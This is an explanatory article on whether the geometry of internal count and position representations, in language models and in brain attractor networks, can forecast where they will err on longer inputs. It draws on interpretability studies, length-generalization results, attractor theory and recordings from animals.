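# Can the geometry of a network's internal count or position predict where it will fail on longer inputs?

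## What does it mean to predict a failure from the shape of a representation?

Brains and artificial neural networks both maintain running estimates of quantities such as an animal's position or the number of characters on a line. These estimates are held in patterns of activity whose shape researchers can measure. For some brain circuits, theorists have derived from that shape how the estimate will go wrong. Whether similar reasoning works for language models is much less settled, especially for inputs longer than any in their training data.

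Text with a fixed line width gives a simple case. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, two nearly identical passages with lines of at most 50 characters. In both, the last line stops at 42 characters, just before the name of a chemical element. If the element is tin, the word fits and brings the line to 46 characters. If it is aluminum, the line would reach 51, so the right continuation is a line break. The model receives only a list of integers, one for each *token* (a word or a piece of a word), so it cannot see the margin as a person can. The integer for "aluminum" does not show that the word has eight letters, and the limit of 50 is implied only by the earlier lines. To put the break in the right place, the model needs an internal estimate of how many characters the line already holds.

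An animal walking home in the dark has a similar problem. Without landmarks, it can estimate its position only by summing its own movements, which biologists call *path integration*. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (Peng, Throm and colleagues, 2025), 17 mice left a home base, searched an arena for a lever, pressed it and returned for food. In complete darkness, their error in the direction of home was larger than in the light, and it grew with the length of the search. *Ant Navigation*, a study of how ants return to the nest, reports that such errors can be systematic as well as random. A systematic error has a direction, which a theory might predict. Attractor-network theory, which treats the brain's position circuits as networks with a continuum of stable states, is one attempt to do so.

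### Curves of activity and how to measure them

The activity of N neurons at one instant is a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space. A *continuous representation* is a pattern of activity that varies smoothly with some quantity, so a small change in the quantity moves the point a small distance. As the quantity varies over its full range, the point traces a curve, or a surface if there are two quantities. This curve or surface is called the *manifold*.

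In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) complain that different studies mean different things by "dimension". A manifold's *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of continuous variables that can index every point on it, which is one for a count or a compass heading and two for a place on the floor. Its *embedding dimension* is the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains it. A flat ring has an embedding dimension of two, but bending the ring out of its plane raises this to three or more, even though a single angle still identifies every point.

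An invented network of three neurons shows how the measurements work. The network represents a count n from 0 to 12. Let θ be 15° times n, and let the neurons' activities be:

- A = 1 + cos θ
- B = 1 + sin θ
- C = (A + B) / 2

A neuron's *tuning curve* is a graph of its activity against n. Neuron A is most active at a count of 0, neuron C at 3, and neuron B at 6.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) takes the thirteen points, one for each count, and finds the straight direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Two directions capture everything here, because C adds nothing beyond A and B. The count has an intrinsic dimension of one, and its curve, half an ellipse, has an embedding dimension of two in a three-dimensional space. Real recordings are noisy, so researchers have to choose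 how much of the variance the directions must capture; Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80 percent as a common cutoff.

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to recover a quantity from a network's activity. The best linear probe for the three neurons estimates the count as 11.05 − 5.05A. It is off by less than one for every count from 0 to 12, and its estimates account for 98% of the variation in the count (an R² of 0.98). The network does not lay its counts out along a straight line, though someone who saw only the R² might well conclude that it does. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues got an R² of 0.985 from a linear probe of Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the average activities for the different counts lie along a twisting curve through about six dimensions.

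The thirteen points do not determine where the activity goes when the count passes 12. If it keeps moving round the ellipse, A rises again, and the probe reads a true count of 18 as 6. If it stops at the last point instead, the probe reads 11 for every larger count. These two networks fail in different ways even though their tuning curves, principal components and probes are identical for counts up to 12. To tell them apart, we need to know something about what moves the activity along the curve.

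### Transformers and recurrent networks

Most language models are transformers, which first convert each token into a vector called its embedding (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The embedding is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector at that token's position that every layer reads from and adds to.

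An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a query vector from the current token's residual stream, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream of every token up to and including the current one. For current token i and source token j, the score is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the average of the value vectors under those weights, passes it through one more matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

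The *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the residual stream. After the last layer, the output layer turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

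The formula for the score doesn't depend on the positions of tokens i and j, so most transformers also have a *positional encoding*. Some add a vector for the absolute position to each token's embedding, as in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). Others adjust the scores according to the distance between the two tokens. Researchers find a transformer's *count manifold* by averaging its residual stream over many tokens that share a count, which gives one point for each count.

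A recurrent network works differently. It has a single hidden state h, and at each step it computes a new state from the old one and the next input x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Everything the network retains about the past must be in its state, h. An error in the state at step 10 therefore enters the computation at step 11, and small errors can accumulate over a thousand steps. Attractor theory describes this repeated update. A transformer does not have to carry a state forward in this way, because it can recalculate what it needs from the whole context at every token, as Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. A wrong count at one word need not make the count at the next word wrong.

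Ebrahimi and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers to add up a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. What a recurrent network learned at one sequence length helped it at others. Transformers shared little across lengths, and what they did share sometimes hurt performance. The researchers take this as a sign that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. The models were small and the task was artificial, but if large models behave the same way, how a transformer handles 40 characters may reveal little about how it handles 80, and a forecast from the geometry at short lengths would have no basis.

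### Inputs longer than any in training

Data are *out-of-distribution* when they are unlike the data a system trained on. Here that mostly means longer inputs, longer delays and larger counts. *Length generalization* is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. In a typical test, from *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), models learn to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and then have to add numbers of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts only if every digit is right. It is harder to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for a commercial language model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training text.

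Theory gives some reason to look for early signs of failure on short inputs. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves for several simplified settings that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs when its internal behavior on shorter inputs can "simulate" its behavior on longer ones.

The simplest way to predict failure is to assume that the model will work up to the longest input in its training and break somewhere after that. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that performance on longer inputs also depends heavily on training time and on regularization, the measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They trained transformers of 400 million parameters on inputs of about 2,000 tokens. With weight decay, which shrinks a network's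 weights during training, performance on longer inputs peaked at around 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps, and the score on a long-context benchmark was 55 percent higher. Dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, held off much of the decline. A larger model that received extra training with dropout, on inputs of about 4,000 tokens, could find a planted piece of information without error in inputs 64 times that long.

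Models with the same training range can fail at very different points, so an internal measurement could help predict where each one fails. Vasylenko and colleagues did not measure count or position manifolds, and their results don't show whether these manifolds would reflect that difference.

### What counts as a prediction

A geometric measurement made inside the training range predicts a failure only if someone can use it to state, in advance, where or how errors will appear outside that range. The statement must also improve on what we could predict from the training range alone. Suppose a model was never trained on a line longer than 150 characters. We could guess that it will fail somewhere beyond 150 without measuring any geometry. A more useful prediction from the geometry would be that beyond 150 the model will count too low and break lines about ten characters late, provided someone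 recorded this before the test and it proved correct.

Decoding a variable is far easier than predicting a failure, and a probe can recover the right count while the model gives the wrong answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples. The model always answered 8. Yet at every layer after the embedding, a linear probe recovered the correct count with an R² above 0.99, even at the layer where the answer 8 took over. The probe may have picked up only the position of the last token, which would have given the same score, because the prompts held between 3 and 15 copies of the word and each extra copy made the prompt one token longer. In either case, the probe's score gave no hint of the error. Jazayeri and Ostojic similarly argue that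 being able to decode a variable from a brain area with a linear readout is no reason to assume that the brain uses such a readout.

Venkatesh then traced the wrong answer to one MLP layer near the end of the network, and switching that layer off changed the answer. This is a causal explanation of a failure that was already known. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats explanation and prediction as opposite directions, with explanation going from behavior to mechanism and prediction going from mechanism to behavior on new inputs. A known failure is easier to explain than a new one is to predict, because a curve with enough bends will usually have one near where the errors appeared. The paper's own method is predictive. It checks whether a language model computes the same internal variables that produced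 its correct answers on familiar inputs, and under distribution shift it predicts correctness better than the model's confidence or ordinary probes do. But it needs measurements taken while the model is processing the new input, so it is closer to detecting a failure as it happens than to predicting one in advance.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) predicted failures on new data using only familiar data. They studied image classifiers, whose manifolds are clouds of points, one for each class of image, whereas a count would give a curve. Classifiers whose clouds had a low effective dimension did worse on new classes, even when their accuracy on the old classes was nearly the same. The pattern held for public models that come with an older and a newer set of weights. When the older set had the higher dimension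 and also scored higher on a companion measure called utility, it did better on new data despite its lower accuracy on the original task. Geometry therefore predicted performance on new data better than accuracy on the original task did. But this method only ranks networks, and a count manifold would have to identify the inputs on which a given network will fail.

The value of a forecast from a network's internals depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well: the string has as many closing as opening parentheses, or the parentheses nest properly. The rules disagree on strings such as `)(`, and the training data contained no such strings. Some attention heads respond to places where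 closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. The presence of these heads, measured on familiar strings, predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule on the new ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A forecast from only each network's depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95. The heads gave the better forecast, 0.73 to 0.54, only when the test networks had combinations of depth and weight decay that were not used to fit the forecasting models. A geometric forecast of where counting fails should be tested against baselines in the same way, including one based on the training range.

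When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in networks with one common type of these heads, the networks followed the nesting rule more often. The heads were a sign that a network would follow the rule, even though they worked against it. A geometric measurement could likewise predict failure well but be little help in fixing it.

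## How does an attractor network hold a position, and how must it fail?

A neuron on its own can sum its inputs over only 10 to 100 milliseconds, but an animal may need to track its heading for a minute or more. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, attribute the difference to positive feedback. Neurons that excite one another can sustain a pattern of activity after the input that caused it has ended.

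An *attractor* is a set of states that all nearby states flow toward. A *continuous attractor* has a continuum of resting states, one for each value the network can hold. These states can form a line, a ring or a torus, and each shape has a standard model.

### A line for eye position

Holding the eyes to one side takes a constant pull from the eye muscles, but the commands that move the eyes are brief pulses. A circuit in the brainstem therefore has to add up the pulses and hold the total, even in the dark. Sebastian Seung modeled this circuit in 1996 as a line attractor. With the whole circuit reduced to a single activity level r, the model is

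τ dr/dt = −r + wr + input

Here τ is the time constant of the response, −r is the natural decay of activity, and wr is the excitation that the circuit feeds back to itself. If w is exactly 1, decay and feedback cancel, so every value of r is a resting state and r stays wherever the last pulse left it. The full circuit has a group of neurons for each side. Each group excites its own members and inhibits the other, so activity rises in one as it falls in the other.

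The cancellation has to be very precise. If τ is 100 milliseconds and w is 0.99, activity decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w), or 10 seconds, and the eyes drift back toward the center. If w is 1.01, activity grows at the same rate and the eyes drift away from the center. Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011), in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, call the first case "leaky" and the second "unstable".

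### A bump on a ring

A head-direction cell fires most when the animal's head points in one direction. Kechen Zhang's 1996 model arranges these cells in a ring, in order of preferred direction. (The cells need not form a ring in the brain, because only the connections matter.) Each cell excites cells with similar preferred directions and inhibits the rest, and all of them receive the same steady input. If the cells start out almost equally active, any group that is slightly more active excites its own members and suppresses the others, which increases the difference. Eventually a single hill of activity remains, called a *bump*, and its center is the stored direction.

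In a simple version of the ring, the connection strength between two cells is J₀ + J₁ cos(θ − θ′), divided by the number of cells, where θ and θ′ are the cells' preferred directions. A negative J₀ provides the broad inhibition, and a positive J₁ provides the local excitation. If all the cells are active, the connections multiply any single-peaked ripple of activity around the ring by J₁/2, so a ripple grows into a bump when J₁ is above 2.

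The growth stops because firing rates cannot fall below zero. As the bump narrows, cells on the far side fall silent, which weakens the feedback until it exactly sustains the bump. For J₁ = 4, this happens when half the ring is silent. The line attractor needs the same exact balance between feedback and decay, but its connection strength must be tuned to produce it, whereas on the ring the width of the bump adjusts. Khona and Fiete draw this distinction in general terms, between line attractors, which need finely tuned feedback strength, and bump networks, which need connections with the right symmetry.

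In the ring, the connection between two cells depends only on the difference between their preferred directions. Because of this symmetry, if a resting bump shifts by one degree, the inputs shift with it, so the shifted bump is also at rest. This is only approximately true with finitely many cells, but the error is small in a large network.

The same symmetry determines which errors persist. The connections restore the bump's shape when noise distorts it, but nothing pushes the bump back when noise slides it along the ring. Khona and Fiete calculate that when each of N neurons has independent noise, only about 1/N of the noise variance lies along a one-dimensional attractor, and the network removes the rest. A single equation for the bump's position can therefore describe the errors of thousands of neurons.

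### How velocity moves the bump

To sum movements, the network must push the bump in proportion to velocity. In Zhang's model, lopsided connections whose strength changes with head velocity push the bump. *A theory of neural integration in the head-direction system* (Hahnloser, Xie and Seung, 2001) analyzes an alternative with fixed connections and two rings. One ring's connections are offset to the right and the other's to the left. While the head is still, both rings receive equal input and their pushes balance. When the head turns right, the ring with rightward connections receives more input, and the bump moves right. The bump's displacement is the sum of all past velocity inputs.

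This sum is accurate only if the bump's speed is proportional to the head's speed. In the two-ring model, proportionality held over a wide range when connections within a ring and between the rings had equal amplitude. With other amplitudes, the bump moved too slowly or too fast during quick turns. The bump reaches its top speed when one ring falls silent, because that ring's opposing push cannot decrease any further. Hahnloser and colleagues derive this limit as the tangent of the offset within a ring, divided by the synaptic time constant. An offset of 45° and a time constant of 100 milliseconds give 10 radians per second, or about 570° per second. If the head turns faster than that, the bump falls behind. Although the ring has no end in angle, the model has this limit on speed, which tests with slow turns would not reveal.

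### A torus for position on the floor

A *grid cell* fires at many places on the floor, which form a triangular lattice. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, modeled grid cells as a flat sheet of neurons. All the connections within the sheet are inhibitory, and the excitation comes from outside. Neurons very close together inhibit each other least, which has much the same effect as local excitation. The sheet forms a triangular lattice of bumps about 13 neurons apart, rather than a single bump.

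In one version of the model, Burak and Fiete connected the neurons at each edge of the sheet to those at the opposite edge, which turns the sheet into a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, with no edges. Each neuron has a preferred direction, either north, south, east or west. Its outgoing connections are offset by two neurons in that direction, and it receives extra input when the rat moves that way. The lattice of bumps therefore slides as the rat walks, and a neuron fires each time a bump passes over it.

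When the lattice has slid by one full spacing, every neuron is back at its original activity. The resting states therefore form a torus as well, and the network is in the same state at any two of the rat's positions that differ by a whole number of periods.

### Gain, leak and diffusion

While the activity stays on the attractor, a single equation can describe the stored position x:

dx/dt = −kx + gv + noise

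The animal's true velocity is v. The gain g should be 1, and the leak rate k should be 0. A wrong gain alone produces a different error from a wrong leak rate alone.

If a rat walks straight away from home and its network's only fault is a gain of 0.95, its estimate of the distance is always 95 percent of the true value. The estimate falls short by 0.5 meters after 10 meters and by 2 meters after 40. The error from a constant gain is proportional to the distance from the start, however long the walk took. If the rat then walks straight home, the shortfalls on the two legs cancel.

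This fault can't be seen in the shape of the manifold. Burak and Fiete explain that if velocity inputs are too weak in one direction, the lattice slides too slowly that way and each neuron's map of the room stretches, while the set of possible activity patterns stays the same. To find the gain, researchers must compare how far the activity moves with how far the animal moves.

Now suppose that g is 1 and the only fault is a leak. At constant velocity, the solution is

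x(t) = (gv/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

and the estimate levels off at gv/k. With a leak of 0.02 per second, the ceiling is 0.2/0.02 = 10 meters. After 10 seconds the rat has walked 2 meters and the estimate is 1.8, an error that would be easy to overlook. After 200 seconds the rat has walked 40 meters and the estimate is 9.8. At twice the speed, the ceiling would be 20 meters.

A leak is the most promising case for forecasting, because someone who knew the leak rate k from the first ten seconds could predict the ceiling on the estimate without seeing a long walk. But a network with no leak and a gain of 0.91 would give almost the same estimate at ten seconds, and its estimate has no ceiling. Stopping the rat would distinguish the two, because the leaking estimate would halve about every 35 seconds while the other would stay where it is.

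Noise remains even with perfect gain and no leak. It moves the stored value in small independent steps, so the variance grows in proportion to time, as 2Dt, where D is the diffusion coefficient. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows as the square root of time. If D is 0.005 square meters per second, the typical error is 0.7 meters after 50 seconds and 1.4 meters after 200. The direction of the error is random, so we can predict the spread over many walks but not the error on any one of them.

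| Fault | After 10 m (50 s) | After 40 m (200 s) | Back home after 10 m out and 10 m back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.95 | 0.5 m short | 2 m short | No error |
| Leak of 0.02 per second | 3.7 m short | 30.2 m short | Estimate is 4.0 m beyond home |
| Diffusion, D = 0.005 m² per second | 0.7 m either way | 1.4 m either way | 1.0 m either way |

The faults are easiest to tell apart on the return journey. A leak reduces the contribution of the older, outward movements more than that of the recent ones, so the position estimate passes through zero before the rat gets home.

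Faults can also mask one another. In a network with both leak and noise, the leak also shrinks random errors, so their variance levels off at D/k. With the numbers above, the random error never exceeds about half a meter. The leaky network's estimates would vary less from trial to trial than those of a perfect integrator with the same noise, but its average estimate would be far worse.

Square-root growth is weak evidence for an attractor, because independent errors in the velocity signal would add up in the same way. Noise can also produce systematic drift. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* describes a model of the eye-position circuit in which disturbed activity returns to the line at a slant, so each random disturbance leaves the stored position slightly nearer the center.

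### How long a simulated grid network stays accurate

Burak and Fiete drove a noise-free toroidal network of 128 × 128 neurons with the recorded path of a rat, which covered about 260 meters in 20 minutes at speeds of up to 1 meter per second. The network's error stayed below 15 centimeters over the whole path, compared with a grid period of about 48 centimeters. A network of 40 × 40 neurons was also accurate enough to produce a clear grid, so without noise the size of the toroidal network made little difference.

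Network size mattered much more once the neurons fired random spikes. When Burak and Fiete set the velocity input to zero, the lattice of bumps wandered, and its squared displacement grew in proportion to time, as in diffusion. They measured how irregular the spikes were with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean. The CV is 1 for a *Poisson process*, in which spikes occur independently of one another. The diffusion coefficient was proportional to CV²/N, where N is the number of neurons.

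Their estimate of how long a grid lasts follows from this. For Poisson spikes, they measured a squared displacement of roughly 2,500/N neurons² per second, which is 0.25 for a network of 10,000 neurons. They counted the grid as lost when the lattice had drifted by 10 neurons, about half its period, which takes 10²/0.25 = 400 seconds in that network. It would take 40 seconds with 1,000 neurons, and 1,600 seconds with 10,000 neurons and half the CV.

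Burak and Fiete found that their networks could integrate velocity accurately for at most 1 to 10 minutes and 10 to 100 meters across the plausible sizes and noise levels they tried. They regard these figures as upper bounds because their simulations assumed accurate velocity inputs and perfectly regular connections. Irregular connections can make the lattice stick at particular positions. A slight perturbation typically turns a continuous attractor into a slow manifold, along which the state gradually drifts.

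### Calculating diffusion from tuning curves

The 2009 simulations measured diffusion. Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, derived it from the properties of the neurons. Let uᵢ be the total synaptic input to neuron i, and let rᵢ = φ(uᵢ) be its firing rate. A prime on u or r means the slope with respect to the stored position, and φ′ is how steeply the rate rises with input. For symmetric connections and Poisson spikes,

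2D = Σ (uᵢ′)² rᵢ / [τ Σ (uᵢ′)² φ′(uᵢ)]²

The numerator adds up the neurons' random pushes on the bump. These pushes come from neurons on the flanks, since a neuron at the peak has zero slope in its input and contributes nothing. Both sums run over all N neurons, so the numerator grows with N and the denominator, which is squared, grows with N². D therefore falls as 1/N, as in the simulations. Steeper tuning also lowers D. If every uᵢ′ doubled and nothing else changed, the numerator would rise fourfold and the denominator sixteenfold, so D would drop to a quarter.

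Burak and Fiete also proved a lower limit on diffusion:

2DJ ≥ 1/τ², where J = Σ (rᵢ′)² / rᵢ

J is the rate of *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely an ideal observer could read the stored position from the network's spikes. It is also geometric, because it measures how far the activity moves along the manifold for a small change in position, relative to the noise in each neuron. Tuning curves alone are enough to calculate J, and with τ they give a minimum for D. This is the closest that any result in attractor theory comes to predicting error from the shape of a representation.

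Suppose a hypothetical ring has 1,000 neurons with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, and each neuron's rate follows a cosine between 8 and 32 spikes per second. J is then 4,000 per square radian per second, so 2D is at least 0.025 square radians per second. After 10 seconds without landmarks, the typical error is at least 0.5 radians, or 29°. If the rates ranged from 0 to 40 with the same mean, the minimum typical error would be 13°. With the original rates but 10,000 neurons, it would be 9°.

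The limit is only a lower bound on how fast the stored value diffuses, and it leaves out gain and leak. A network with symmetric connections reaches this bound at every position only if φ is exponential over the range of inputs it receives. With any other φ, the stored value diffuses faster than the tuning curves imply.

Noise may add a systematic drift if D varies along the attractor. Burak and Fiete estimate this drift to be of order t/N, which for large networks and short times is much smaller than the random error, of order √(t/N). Small adjustments to the connections could remove the drift, but no adjustment can remove the random error. On a ring, the random error eventually stops growing, when every direction is equally likely and the typical error is 104°.

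### What happens at an edge

Real tissue may not have the wrap-around connections of a torus, so Burak and Fiete also simulated sheets with edges. When the connections and inputs stopped at the edge, the lattice of bumps became distorted there. The distortion ruined the grid for every neuron, including those in the middle, where the lattice looked normal. Weakening the connections gradually toward the edge generally left the lattice distorted, with a band of highly active neurons along the border.

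Fading the external input worked better. With a gradual enough fade, a noise-free sheet of 128 × 128 neurons tracked the rat as accurately as the torus. As the lattice slid, bumps disappeared at one edge and new ones formed in the right places at the other. Burak and Fiete could not get comparable accuracy from a much smaller sheet with edges.

A slightly sharper fade made integration fail, but a snapshot of the activity would not have predicted this because the lattice still looked regular. The lattice rotated as it slid, and it did not move at all when the rat's speed was below about 10 centimeters per second. At 5 centimeters per second, a rat could walk 3 meters in a minute without changing the network's position estimate.

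Burak and Fiete explain the difference with an energy landscape, in which the network's state moves toward lower energy. On the torus, the resting states all have the same energy, so even a weak velocity input moves the network from one to the next. An edge makes the energy vary with the lattice's position, because some positions fit the border better than others. A weak input cannot push the state over the resulting energy barriers, so the lattice stays *pinned*. The torus resists rotation, but on a circular sheet with edges the lattice can rotate without changing its energy. Larger sheets have lower barriers because the border is a smaller share of the whole.

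Edges also do more damage when there is noise, because the lattice can rotate. With Poisson spikes, the lattice on a sheet of 128 × 128 neurons was expected to rotate by 15° in about 85 seconds. With much more regular spikes (a CV of about 0.35), this took about 680 seconds. The lattice on a torus keeps its orientation, so a torus tolerates noisier neurons.

On a bounded line, the failure happens at the end of the range. Firing rates cannot go below zero or above some maximum, so the line of resting states has to end. Suppose it ends at 10 meters and the rat walks to 15. The estimate is correct up to 10 meters and then stays there. If the rat turns back, the estimate immediately starts falling from 10 and remains 5 meters too low until a landmark corrects it. A leak can also hold an estimate at 10 meters, but its errors begin long before that point, and its ceiling changes with walking speed,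 while the end of a bounded line stays in the same place.

The estimates below 10 meters give no sign of this failure, just as the three-neuron network's activity at counts up to 12 did not show where it would go next. Predicting where the estimate stops would require knowing which neurons are close to their limits, or how far the connections extend the line of resting states.

A closed curve has no end, so its readings wrap around. For example, a single grid with a period of 48 centimeters, read along one direction, gives the same reading at 50 centimeters as at 2 centimeters. This wrapping is harmless for head direction, because 370° and 10° are the same heading, but it becomes an edge failure when the quantity does not repeat, such as distance.

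### Several grids with different periods

Wrap-around is a serious limit for a rat because rats in the wild may forage over 100 meters to 1 kilometer, while the measured grid periods were no greater than 1 meter (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008, *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*). But grid cells come in *modules*, groups of cells that share a period. Each module gives the rat's position within that period, called the *phase*, and the phases of several modules together can identify the rat's position over a range far longer than the longest period.

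If two modules have periods of 30 and 49 centimeters, and positions along a line are measured in whole centimeters, the phases at 100 centimeters are 10 and 2, the remainders after dividing 100 by 30 and by 49. The same pair does not recur until 30 × 49 = 1,470 centimeters later, so two grids that each repeat within half a meter can together label almost 15 meters. Each further module with a suitable period multiplies the range again.

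The drawback is that nearby pairs of phases can belong to distant places. Suppose noise shifts the second module's phase by 1 centimeter, so the phases are 10 and 3. The only position within the range that fits is 640 centimeters, which is 5.4 meters from the true position.

Errors that the modules share are much milder. If both phases move forward by 1 centimeter, to 11 and 3, the combined reading is 101 centimeters. A wrong velocity signal that reaches every module equally therefore causes a gradual error. Diffusion is dangerous because each module drifts independently. The combined estimate can stay nearly right for a while and then jump by meters, so the square-root rule for one module's phase does not apply to the position read from all of them.

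Using only part of the range makes these jumps avoidable. Suppose the rat is in a 2-meter enclosure. No position there has phases of 10 and 3, so that reading must contain an error. The closest matches are 100 and 101 centimeters, and choosing either one limits the error to 1 centimeter. *Grid cells generate an analog error-correcting code for singularly precise neural computation* (Sreenivasan and Fiete, 2011) analyzes the grid code this way and finds that a simple neural network can make such corrections. Repeating these corrections as noise accumulates greatly improves the position estimate.

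The benefit extends beyond grid cells. Koyluoglu, Pertzov and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory*, showed that noisy persistent-activity networks preserve a value much better when it is suitably encoded before storage than when it is stored directly. Even then, precision has an upper bound that falls as storage time and the number of items increase.

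With a fixed number of neurons, increasing the code's range makes it drift faster. Burak and Fiete point out that capacity is greatest with many small modules, but accurate path integration needs many neurons in each module. By their figures, one module of 10,000 neurons with Poisson spikes drifts by half a period in about 400 seconds. If the same neurons formed ten modules, each would drift that far in 40 seconds. If the decoder can tolerate an error of only a tenth of a period, the typical drift in these smaller modules reaches that limit in 1.6 seconds, unless the network corrects its phases or a landmark resets them first.

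## Do animals and people make the predicted errors?

Attractor theory's predictions about the shape of a circuit's activity and about its errors need separate evidence, because the theory could be right about the first and wrong about the second. The predicted shape has better support, and much of that support came after the prediction. In 2009, Burak and Fiete wrote that proof of continuous attractors in the brain had still not been found, and they proposed looking for it in the correlations between grid cells.

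### Rings and tori in recorded activity

The best-documented ring is in the fruit fly. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes a ring-shaped brain structure that contains "compass" neurons. A bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, even in darkness, and persists when the fly stops. The connections between the neurons resemble those of a ring attractor.

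In mammals, the activity of head-direction cells also traces a ring, but researchers have not been able to measure the cells' connections. Some of these cells do not fit the attractor theory. *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region* describes an experiment that switched the light patterns on the walls around an animal. Head-direction cells that fire in time with the brain's theta rhythm kept their firing relations to one another. Attractor dynamics did not constrain how the cells without this rhythm changed.

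The theory predicts that two grid cells that are neighbors on the torus will fire together wherever the animal is. Early recordings of cell pairs support this. *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated* (Waaga, Agmon and colleagues, 2022) recounts that cells in the same module keep their firing relations over time, across environments and during sleep.

But pairs of cells cannot reveal the whole surface. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded from three rats and identified six modules, with 66 to 189 grid cells in each. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components, which gave a cloud of points, one for each moment. They placed a ball around every point and let the balls grow. As the balls merge, holes open in the combined shape and later close. Holes that survive over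 a wide range of ball sizes reflect the overall shape of the cloud. A torus has one connected piece, two loops and one hollow interior. All six modules had these features when the rats foraged in an open arena, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

The torus also remained on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the cells' firing fields no longer formed a regular spatial pattern. Each cell's preferred position on the torus differed by about 32° on average from its position in the open arena, compared with 136° when Gardner and colleagues shuffled the cells. A sleeping rat is not moving and has no landmarks to guide it, but five of the six modules still had the torus during REM sleep and four had it during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus even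 in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed in place.

Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, show that neural oscillations play a key role in whether the torus appears in the data. A torus therefore doesn't directly show the connections in Burak and Fiete's model. It also doesn't show how large the errors will be, because a network could have a perfect torus and still lose track of the animal's position within a minute.

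### Diffusion in memory for a location

A monkey sees a brief cue, remembers its location through a delay and then moves its eyes there. If prefrontal neurons store the location as a bump of activity that diffuses, the bump's final position should determine where the eyes land. A neuron that prefers a location slightly clockwise of the cue should fire more than usual on trials in which the bump has moved clockwise, and on those trials the eyes should land clockwise of the cue too.

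In *Bump attractor dynamics in prefrontal cortex explains behavioral precision*, Wimmer, Nykamp and colleagues (2014) tested four predictions of this model on recordings from monkeys. One test compared tuning curves from trials in which the eye movements ended in different places. Variations in prefrontal activity during the delay predicted the small errors in the eye movements that followed.

This result counts against the idea that the errors arise only when the monkey moves its eyes, since a purely motor error would not appear in activity during the delay. But it does not show where the noise comes from. Prefrontal neurons could generate it or receive it from another area, and their activity would predict the error in both cases.

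The time course of another memory error has been harder to explain with attractor models. In the same kind of task, the remembered location shifts toward the location from the previous trial, and *Ghosts in the machine* reports that this bias grows with the length of the current delay. Standard attractor models easily reproduced the spatial profile of the bias but got its dependence on time wrong. This is a serious failure because predicting errors at longer delays requires the right time course.

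### Drift toward preferred colors

If the connections in a ring are slightly uneven, only a few of its states remain stable and the others drift toward them. *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory* (Panichello, DePasquale and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in people and monkeys, whose memories of colors drifted toward a few stable values. The drift biased the memories but also reduced the effect of random diffusion.

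An invented example shows why this can be a good trade. Suppose a color on a 360° wheel diffuses with D = 10 square degrees per second. After 10 seconds, the typical error is 14°. A pull toward the nearest stable color, at a rate of 10 percent of the remaining distance per second, reduces the random error to 9°. But it also shifts a color that starts 20° from a stable one by 13°, for a combined error of 16°. For a color that starts 10° away, the combined error is 11°. If the stable colors are 40° apart and all colors are equally common, the typical error is about 12°, so the uneven ring is more accurate on average than the perfect one, though it is worse for some colors.

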